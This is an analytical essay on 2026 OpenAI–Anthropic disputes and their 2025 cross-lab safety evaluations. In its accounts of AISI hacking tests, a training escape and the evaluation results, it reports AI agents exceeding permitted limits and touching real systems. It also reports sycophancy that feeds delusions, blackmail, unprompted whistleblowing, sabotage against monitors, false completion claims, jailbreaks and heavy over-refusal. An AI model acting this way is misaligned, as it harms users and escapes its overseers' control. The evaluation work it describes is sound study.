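The 2026 disputes between OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to settle than the cases of Grok 4 and the Erdős problems, where public documents established the main facts. This was because they concerned how a military contract would work in practice, why a rival had signed it, and how far each company should hold back its own models. OpenAI strengthened its contract after heavy criticism. Amodei's harshest attack on the contract became public two days later, so it probably had little to do with the change.

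### The Pentagon contract

Early in 2026, Anthropic was negotiating with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over the military's use of its model Claude. The department wanted permission for "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The talks collapsed on 27 February, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts military contractors' use of a company's products. Within hours, OpenAI made a deal accepting the wording Anthropic had refused.

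OpenAI published its defence the next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. It argued that technical safeguards would enforce these limits better than usage policies alone. The models would run only in OpenAI's cloud, behind filters that the company controlled, and OpenAI staff with security clearance would stay involved. OpenAI claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, "including Anthropic's". It also said it had told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

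Amodei had already given his staff a much darker account in a memo of about 1,600 words, which he sent to more than 2,000 employees on the Friday. The Decoder described the memo in *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Amodei wrote that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

### What outsiders could check in the memo

The contract's wording was the easiest part to check because OpenAI had published some of it. The surveillance clause forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, explained that this wording did not stop the department from using personal data bought from commercial brokers.

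OpenAI's original clause did not mention purchased data, the gap Anthropic said it feared most. Amodei told his staff that, near the end of the talks, the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Only the negotiators can confirm that offer, but any reader could check OpenAI's clause.

Amodei also objected that the rule requiring human control of weapons was only a Pentagon policy, which Hegseth could change on his own. OpenAI replied in its published defence that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood on the day of signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The clause OpenAI published supports this only in part. It cites a dated version of the department's directive when it requires testing of autonomous systems, but it bans the AI from directing weapons only "where law, regulation,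 or Department policy requires human control", and gives no date for that condition. The full contract might resolve the ambiguity, but OpenAI has not released it.

In the memo, Amodei also claimed that a language model cannot determine whether a person is supervising a weapon, whether the data it is analysing describes Americans or foreigners, or whether anyone consented to the data's collection. A user can often get round a refusal by misdescribing the data. Specialists can test these claims on any similar model, so they deserve more weight than Amodei's opinion of OpenAI's character.

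OpenAI relied on its other layers of protection instead. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That argument is reasonable for weapons, but a cloud-only contract does much less to prevent surveillance, because a model in a data centre is well suited to searching a large database. On surveillance, OpenAI's case depends on its filters and cleared staff, and outsiders cannot observe how well either works on classified tasks.

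Amodei's figure of 80% was an impression, which he himself called a "general sense". OpenAI's claim to have better guardrails than Anthropic was no easier to verify. The company qualified it with "based on what we know", which suggests that it had not seen all of Anthropic's terms either.

### What Amodei said about motive

Amodei criticised OpenAI's motives as well as the safeguards. He wrote that OpenAI had accepted the deal mainly because its leaders "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses". NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* repeated this passage from TechCrunch. Amodei also accused Altman of trying to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic.

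The evidence for the first charge was weak. Amodei said that Palantir, the data-analysis company through which Anthropic had been serving US agencies, had offered a system that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir had assumed that Anthropic only needed something to calm unhappy staff. Even if he was right, this is evidence of Palantir's opinion of AI companies and only weak evidence of why OpenAI signed. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans also told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its defence contract.

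OpenAI's conduct fits more than one explanation. The company publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the government to offer all labs the same terms. Connie LaRossa, who led its US national security policy, said it was working to get the designation removed. That counts against the idea that Altman wanted Anthropic punished. But OpenAI was also benefiting from Anthropic's exclusion, because the State Department and other agencies had begun switching to its models. It could have opposed the punishment sincerely, or because doing so looked good and was unlikely to succeed.

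Amodei also gave a political explanation in the memo, writing that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump. Public records can confirm such a donation, but not that it influenced the Defense Department.

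Amodei wrote in his memo to staff that OpenAI's "spin/gaslighting" was failing with the public, and that his main concern was to stop it working on OpenAI's employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch". The two companies recruit from the same small group of researchers, so his comments about a rival's employees were partly about hiring. The insult was odd because many of those employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position.

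### Whether the memo changed the contract

On 6 March, Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) argued that the memo appeared accurate because OpenAI "subsequently rewrote" its contract to address many of Amodei's concerns. The dates make it unlikely that the memo forced the rewrite.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 27 February | OpenAI announces its deal, and Amodei sends the memo to his staff |
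| Saturday 28 February | OpenAI publishes its defence and parts of the contract |
| Monday 2 March | OpenAI announces the amendment |
| Wednesday 4 March | The Information publishes the memo |
| Thursday 5 March | Amodei apologises |

In the notes to its programme *TITV Breaking News* (2026), The Information confirmed that Amodei sent the memo on the Friday. OpenAI dates the amendment to 2 March, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) places it on the Tuesday. The difference is probably due to time zones, since MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) logged Altman's announcement at 02:39 GMT on 3 March, when it was still Monday evening in the United States. On either date, OpenAI amended the contract before the public had read the memo.

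There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic passed the contents to OpenAI over the weekend, though it is possible, and OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to act. Employees and members of the public were angry about the deal. NDTV reported that a website organising a boycott claimed more than 2.5 million people had left ChatGPT, although the site based that estimate on sign-ups, social-media shares and app data. Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

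Anthropic may still have influenced the amendment through its public statements. It had published its reasons for rejecting the department's terms by 28 February, when OpenAI replied to them. The new clause also forbids surveillance using "commercially acquired" personal data, which is close to the bulk data that Anthropic had worried about. Civil-liberties groups and lawyers had similar worries, so nobody can say how much credit Anthropic deserves. But a public objection to a specific kind of data seems more likely to have contributed than a secret memo about Altman's honesty.

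The amendment shows that Amodei was right about a weakness in the surveillance clause. On 28 February OpenAI had said it was confident that nobody could use its models for mass surveillance under the contract, and two days later it added words to prevent that. But the amendment doesn't show that he was right in the rest of his memo. Altman announced nothing new on autonomous weapons, as RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, pointed out. And because employees were among those demanding the change, it is equally consistent with Amodei's theory that OpenAI wanted to placate them and with the theory that OpenAI's leaders cared about surveillance.

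The new wording did not end the argument. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that lawyers and employees still objected to terms such as "deliberate", which might permit surveillance that the government called incidental. LaRossa said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services, but the new clauses OpenAI published do not include this promise. The Intercept (2026) noted that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the promise was binding. Katrina Mulligan, who worked on national security at OpenAI, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but on 3 March she told a critic on X that she was not obliged to share contract language.

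### The apology and its costs

The day after the leak, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said that he had written it within hours of several bad announcements, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was out of date. He did not withdraw any particular claim, so readers can't tell whether he still believed that OpenAI's safeguards were mostly theatre or that Altman had lied.

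This ambiguity makes the memo weak evidence of what Amodei thought. He wrote it for staff on a day when their company had lost its government business, and he apologised while seeking an agreement with the same government. He had a reason to adjust his stated opinion for each audience. The apology weakens the accusations more than the technical arguments, which don't depend on his sincerity.

The leak hurt Anthropic more visibly than it hurt OpenAI. Semafor reported that the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute until the memo appeared, and Peers, in *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, also thought the memo had made a settlement less likely. Anthropic received the formal letter of designation on the day of the leak, but Hegseth had announced the designation five days earlier, so the leak may not have caused the letter. Amodei said Anthropic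 had not leaked the memo, which is easy to believe given the damage it did to the company.

People who had sympathised with Anthropic also criticised Amodei for insulting OpenAI's staff. Altman said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked those in power, which Nolan read as a veiled answer to the remark about dictators. His statement did not address the technical claims, nor did most of the argument that followed.

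### Untested governance

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised Anthropic's governance as untested. The trustees who elect part of Anthropic's board are supposed to keep the company to its public mission. Anyone can look up how they get their powers, but outsiders can't know whether the trustees would use them to stop a profitable but dangerous release unless they have to make that choice.

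Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February offers limited evidence about how well its trustees and board oversee the company. Neither stopped it from weakening its promise to delay dangerous models. Readers who think the old promise was essential will see this as a failure of oversight, while those who accept Anthropic's argument against pausing alone may think the trustees judged correctly.

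Achiam's own employer has faced a harder test. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Someone at OpenAI therefore has good reason to doubt that a board's formal powers will survive a real conflict. But the same history makes the criticism awkward as a comparison between the companies, since an untested structure could still turn out better than one that failed. The sensible remedy for both labs is to publish what their overseers may block and to report when they have blocked something.

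### Rivals without names

Companies usually avoid naming competitors in their official documents. In its account of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI named Anthropic when comparing the two companies' contracts, but it made its broadest accusation against "other AI labs", which it said had reduced or removed their guardrails in national-security work. Readers could not tell which labs it meant or check whether the charge was true, and no lab had to answer it.

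A report on two accidents that summer shows the habit more clearly. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits. The institute had told the agents to break into three simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Some agents then interacted with real accounts and services outside the simulation.

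The institute identified 19 such events. OpenAI wrote that two involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and that the other 17 involved models from "another lab". In the first of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol found and used an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that the other lab's agent had left exposed. In the second, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

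The count makes OpenAI look better than the unnamed lab, but it cannot support a comparison of their models because OpenAI did not say how many tests the institute had run on each. If the other lab's models had 17 times as many attempts, they would have had half OpenAI's rate of events per attempt. The institute also acknowledged that it had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, so it was partly responsible.

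OpenAI did not explain why it left out the name. Courtesy may have been part of the reason, and the institute may have wanted to publish its own findings first. The earlier argument about shared faults suggests another likely reason, since OpenAI was reporting two accidents of its own and had little to gain from a dispute over which company had more. A second testing company, Irregular, had accidentally given OpenAI's models internet access during a test, and one model broke into a real website. OpenAI noted that Irregular had found related incidents with other labs' models.

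Leaving out the lab's name has advantages when labs need to cooperate, and OpenAI said it would bring other labs, evaluators and government institutes together to improve testing. But the omission also weakens accountability. If OpenAI had named the lab and given the number of tests, readers could have asked that lab for its account. Instead, they had to rely on the institute's own report.

### Pretraining loss and who should publish it

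By the autumn, both companies were arguing that AI was advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from the isolated system where it was training. The companies agreed on the general problem, so their disagreement shifted to what a responsible lab should reveal and promise.

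In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure means better predictions.

Pachocki's post on OpenAI's website gives the loss as log-perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of L means that the model assigned the correct token a probability of e^(−L) on average, using the geometric mean. The probabilities below follow from that formula.

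| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

As Pachocki pointed out, these changes look small compared with the differences in what the models could do. He argued that surprising new abilities appear as the loss falls, and that nobody can predict which ones. He therefore proposed that labs agree on a level of loss they would not go below until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

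He also acknowledged the measure's weaknesses. Labs use different data and test on different text, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Loss does not correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest value it could reach, so progress may appear to slow near that limit even as the models improve quickly. It also does not capture gains from later training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made recent models much more capable.

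That last omission is serious. Zvi observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated two very different models as roughly equal. He also reported that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the company's measurement method. Zvi still thought the disclosure valuable, because a steady trend within one company's models can show whether progress is speeding up even if the figures do not compare well across companies.

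Outsiders used the disclosure to put pressure on Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI, his former employer, and added that it had shared more than Anthropic. His praise is especially credible because he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Ajeya Cotra, of the testing organisation METR, hoped other companies would follow.

Microsoft followed OpenAI's lead when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, reported a loss of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was unusually sound because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies split text into tokens the same way. But Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, so its support is weak evidence that a rival without such ties would accept OpenAI's measure.

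Anthropic had not published equivalent figures when Zvi wrote. He noted that the company had said it preferred tests of specific capabilities, but complained that it had not named a concrete alternative to loss. He also offered the innocent explanation that legal restrictions on Anthropic's public statements after its listing would last until 14 December, and that investors might sue over a significant number left out of its prospectus. If those restrictions are the main reason, Anthropic could answer its critics soon after they end.

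### The posts of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman and Brockman published a shorter post within hours. OpenAI may well have prepared its post before it could read Amodei's, although the timing made the two look like an exchange.

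Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model more capable than its predecessors before using it in research to make future models more capable. He wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He also proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent auditors with the power to block models, and outside evaluators working inside each company.

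Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's capabilities relative to people's, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. Each step past a limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quoted them calling perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to say the same.

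Reece (2026) wrote in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei worried more about how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman worried more about how much smarter than people it should get.

| | Amodei's essay | Altman and Brockman's post |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait before a new model helps build the next | A ceiling on capability that labs can raise |
| How to measure it | Days since training ended | Perplexity, with other tests |
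| Who would check | Auditors, outside evaluators and regulators | Not specified |
| Cost already accepted | At least six weeks' delay | A pause in September and publication of its losses |

Each proposal is strongest where the other is vague. OpenAI offered a number that labs could track but, as Constantin pointed out, did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Amodei described who should enforce the rules. A waiting period is also easy to define, but it does not stop a lab from reaching a dangerous level of capability more slowly. The two sides agreed on something important, since Amodei also wanted regulators to be able to block models that exceeded certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

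Neither company could easily prove the sacrifice it claimed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or would see the new one. The 14-day wait is also hard for outsiders to verify, because Anthropic exempts safety research and decides which research counts. OpenAI's September pause is similarly hard to verify. Outside evaluators with access to training records could determine whether each company's claim is true.

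The one useful piece of evidence Tech Trenches found was Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, which already said the company had chosen to delay a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which makes the delay more believable. Because the filing came before Pachocki's disclosure in November, that disclosure cannot have shamed Anthropic into the delay. Part of the essay's news was therefore a month old. Anthropic's shares still rose about 7% that morning, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the essay.

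OpenAI's post contained a careful complaint about its rivals. The company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reece took the passage on perplexity as a request to Anthropic in particular. The criticism was fairer than most of what the companies had said about each other in March, because OpenAI had already done what it was asking others to do, and a lab could answer by publishing a number.

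### Concessions and hardened positions

OpenAI's amendment was the clearest concession in these disputes. The criticism that could have contributed to it was public, specific and shared by many people with no stake in Anthropic. Neither company conceded anything to the charges about its motives, although Amodei apologised for his manner and OpenAI admitted to haste.

Relations remained hostile. In a later memo to staff, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, accused Anthropic of using accounting that made its revenue look larger than it was, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. Her charge was easier to test than Amodei's because accountants can examine how a company reports its revenue. It did not concern safety, and it suggests that the leaders of both companies had come to see attacking the other as a normal part of competing for customers and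 staff.

By November the tone had improved, and the companies were making demands that their rivals could meet. This is some evidence against the fear that the March quarrel would prevent any discussion of common limits. The change had other causes, including the summer's accidents, which gave both companies an interest in rules that would bind everyone. A formal agreement between them would still face the competition-law problems that apply to any joint pause.

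Amodei believes that pressure from recruits works better than public argument. In a passage of the November essay quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, labs could influence one another without public criticism because they badly want talented staff.

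Amodei named no company that had changed in this way, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors. Zvi also objected that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever they think its leaders value, so a rival could copy a practice that mattered little to anyone's decision. Amodei's account of recruitment is plausible, but so far only his word supports it. Recruiters at other labs could test it by publishing records of why candidates turn them down and whether company policy later changes.

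## Labs testing each other's models

A published test of a rival's model gives readers more evidence than Amodei's account of what recruits tell other labs. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and each found areas where the other's models did at least as well as its own. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the results now matter mainly as evidence of how far a competitor can be trusted to run such a test.

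### How the exchange worked

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included for comparison. OpenAI (2025) compared the same six models on its own tests. Two of them, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The Claude models can answer with or without this step.

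Both teams tested the models through an API, the interface that software developers use, and each company relaxed some of its API's external safety filters to allow the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves rather than to ChatGPT or the Claude app, where extra instructions and filters might have made the behaviour safer.

The companies exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. Anthropic said this was to avoid major misunderstandings. The exchange let each company correct errors, but it also gave each a chance to argue for gentler wording.

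### What Anthropic found

Anthropic automated most of its testing. The auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. It played the user, invented the situation and made up the output of any software tools. The researchers gave it 250 short instructions as starting points. One was to pose as a partner in a wealth-management firm and leave a file ordering the AI adviser to push clients into high-fee investments. GPT-4.1 complied and helped move a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky funds.

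Claude Opus 4 then judged the conversations. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. The judge's input did not identify the model being scored unless that model named itself. Researchers also read some of the conversations.

Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". o3 did at least as well as the best Claude models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful projects, such as planning attacks or making drugs, when their instructions encouraged cooperation. A direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but often needed a more elaborate pretext, while Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

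Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a user's apparent delusions. It typically began by suggesting that the user seek help, then supported the delusions after the user ignored the suggestion for a few turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, but in one conversation o3 also accepted a simulated cancer patient's belief that her oncologist was poisoning her and advised her on collecting evidence.

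Anthropic's report is inconsistent about o4-mini. Its opening summary rates both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Claude, but its detailed findings rate o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures. VentureBeat quoted the report's statement that these three models "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". The favourable verdict on o3 is much better supported than the one on o4-mini.

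Some results were unflattering to Claude. Opus 4 was modestly more likely than any other model tested to send evidence of apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. Claude models were also the most successful at sabotage in SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while a second model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic attributed most of this advantage to Claude working better with the company's testing software.

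### What OpenAI found

One of the four areas OpenAI tested was the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its developer's instructions above a user's requests. In the simplest test, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. When users kept urging a model to break its instructions, both Claude models did slightly better than o3.

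OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with roughly 1,200 prompts, made by disguising each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. One trick that worked on it was to ask how people had done something harmful "in the past". But when OpenAI's staff read the answers marked as failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one case, a landlord wanted polite cover for turning away disabled tenants. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and said to apply them equally, but the grader counted this as a failure. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with Claude.

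The hallucination tests measured how often models state falsehoods as fact when they cannot search the web. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

Whether a model should decline questions it might get wrong depends on how much harm a false answer does. OpenAI found that on short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the cautious model scores 15 × (1 − c) and the bold one 50 × (1 − c). The bold model scores higher if c is below 1 and lower if c is above 1. A lab could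 choose whichever scoring rule favours its own product without falsifying anything. OpenAI described both sides of the trade-off but singled out Claude's refusals as something that needed attention.

Claude refused often but was still unreliable when it did answer. On music questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the time and was right on only a quarter of the rest, so it answered about 5% of all the questions correctly and 14% wrongly.

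OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test models for scheming. They built 13 simulated jobs and ran each 100 times. In one, they gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether it falsely claimed to have finished. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed almost no difference overall.

### How often each tester's own model won

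The table covers the tests on which the companies' written findings allow a ranking.

| Tester | Test | Who did best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protecting a password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3, equally |
| OpenAI | Protecting a secret phrase | Claude, level with o3 or slightly ahead |
| OpenAI | Obeying instructions despite user pressure | Claude |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grader errors |
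| OpenAI | Acting as a maths tutor without giving away answers | o3 and Sonnet 4 were the top two |
| OpenAI | Facts about real people | OpenAI on correct answers, Claude on fewest errors |
| OpenAI | Short factual questions | OpenAI on correct answers, Claude on fewest errors |
| OpenAI | Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Avoiding sycophancy | o3 |
| Anthropic | Refusing misuse in prepared scenarios | o3 and Sonnet 4, about equally |
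| Anthropic | Refusing misuse when the auditor chose its own approach | Claude, slightly |
| Anthropic | Avoiding strange spiritual talk | o3 and o4-mini |
| Anthropic | Lowest success at secret sabotage | OpenAI's models |

The tester's own models won outright on only two of the 13 tests, while the rival's models won outright on four. OpenAI also discounted most of its own win. This is good evidence that neither company rigged its tests to win everywhere, but it falls well short of showing that the tests were neutral.

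A lab's model might really perform better on the lab's own tests, because developers train their models to do well on whatever they measure. It might also do worse because of how the lab found its test prompts. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If one lab collects 100 prompts on which its own model failed and tries them on both models, its own model fails all 100 and the rival fails about 10, so the rival looks ten times safer.

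OpenAI tested how Claude handled user pressure by replaying conversations that people had found to break particular OpenAI models. It acknowledged that Claude could therefore be expected to do well. Most of the scheming tests also targeted OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults and had to modify them to run them on o3 and o4-mini. In the modified version, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but these rates cannot fairly be compared with Claude's.

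### How a tester's interest can affect the result

A lab that wanted to embarrass a competitor could test for faults it already knew the competitor's models had. An exchange limits this, because the competitor also chooses tests for the first lab's models. It gives less protection against faults neither lab thinks to look for.

Using Claude as the judge creates a subtler problem. Anthropic hid the models' names from it, but Claude might still recognise the style of its own model family or share that family's blind spots. If Anthropic's training had taught Claude that warm encouragement suits a distressed user, for example, it might not penalise a model for giving too much.

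Suppose Claude and another model each misbehave in 10% of conversations, and the judge overlooks one in five of Claude's faults but one in ten of the other model's. The measured rates would be 8% and 9%. A bias of this size could reverse a close ranking, such as the one between o3 and Sonnet 4 on misuse, but could not explain a large gap. Claude gave o3 good scores, which is evidence against crude favouritism. Labs could measure the bias by having judges from several companies score the same conversations.

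Anthropic was more familiar with its own models than with OpenAI's, and this affected the tests. It had built its testing software for Claude, and in most tests it passed tool instructions as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. The software also failed to preserve a reasoning model's private notes between turns, and Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible. These handicaps could also make OpenAI's models look safer. A model that makes errors with tools is worse at sabotage, so it may look safer in SHADE-Arena than it would with better software.

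OpenAI's models accept a separate developer message, which takes priority over the user's requests. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI gave up this advantage in its main comparison and used only system messages. With developer messages, o3 scored above 0.98 on the maths-tutor test and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75.

Anthropic reported broad impressions rather than precise comparisons because it had more access to its own models and more experience with them, and because it tested them without extended reasoning. It also warned that the scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios. OpenAI gave similar warnings. Both companies still published charts showing the models side by side, which encourages readers to make the comparisons they had warned against.

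Anthropic found that o3 refused reasonable requests in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. If all 1,250 conversations were independent, the standard error on the 4% figure would be only about half a percentage point, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But a biased set of scenarios or a biased judge would affect every conversation, so running more of them would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

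Finally, a tester can leave out results it dislikes. Simultaneous publication made this riskier because the companies had shown each other their results. Labs could make it harder still by announcing their tests before running them. The timing also reduced the commercial damage. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and it repeatedly mentioned the new model's improvements when discussing the old models' faults. Anthropic similarly pointed to progress in Claude Opus 4.1. Theory predicts that rivals will stay quiet about faults they share, but an exchange is easier to accept when both can say they have begun fixing theirs.

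### Tests without the rival's cooperation

A developer can also test competitors' models without being tested in return, and publish the scores in its own system card. The same biases can arise, and there is no report from the other lab to balance them. The developer chooses the tests, the settings and the competing models, and may choose them after seeing the results.

If a lab runs 20 tests comparing its own model with an equally safe rival, and each model is equally likely to win each test, the lab's model has an 87% chance of winning at least eight. The lab can then publish only those eight and report that its model won every time. The number of first places in a system card therefore means little unless readers know how many tests the lab ran. Published tests that the lab's own model loses are more informative, because the lab had a reason to leave them out.

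One-sided tests are still useful because, if the publisher releases its questions and settings, anyone with customer access can repeat the work, including the rival. Anthropic preferred open release for the long run, and Bowman and colleagues thought it would reach more developers and outside evaluators. They expected closely coordinated exercises to remain "a small part" of the company's safety testing, because these take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. However, open materials do not give a tester relaxed filters or oblige a company to publish what it finds.

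### Who controls access

Rivals can test each other's released models only while they remain customers. On 1 August 2025, between the joint tests and their publication, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quoted Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty, who said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5 and called this a direct violation of the company's terms. The Decoder noted that those terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products.

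OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, defended the company's use of Claude, saying it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems". She called Anthropic's decision to revoke access disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduced her statement from WIRED, along with Nulty's promise that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

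The cut-off affected a different OpenAI team from the one that took part in the exchange, according to Dataconomy. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who helped arrange the joint tests, said the two events were unrelated.

Nulty's exception is hard to apply because a lab can use the same prompts to check whether a competitor's model is safe and to improve its own product. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had compared Claude's answers with its own models' on coding, creative writing and safety topics such as self-harm and defamation, and had used the results to adjust its models. Anthropic has to decide which purpose counts, so a rival that wants to publish an unwelcome result depends on the goodwill of the company it is testing. An independent evaluator could run the tests instead and give the rival only the scores.

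A company can also restrict testers without closing their accounts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the restriction visible, so that flagged requests would openly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had not aimed the measure at safety testers, and there is no sign that it spoiled a rival's test. But a rival's safety questions could easily resemble requests about model development, and a tester who unknowingly received weakened answers would publish wrong results.

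### Amazon's report on Fable 5

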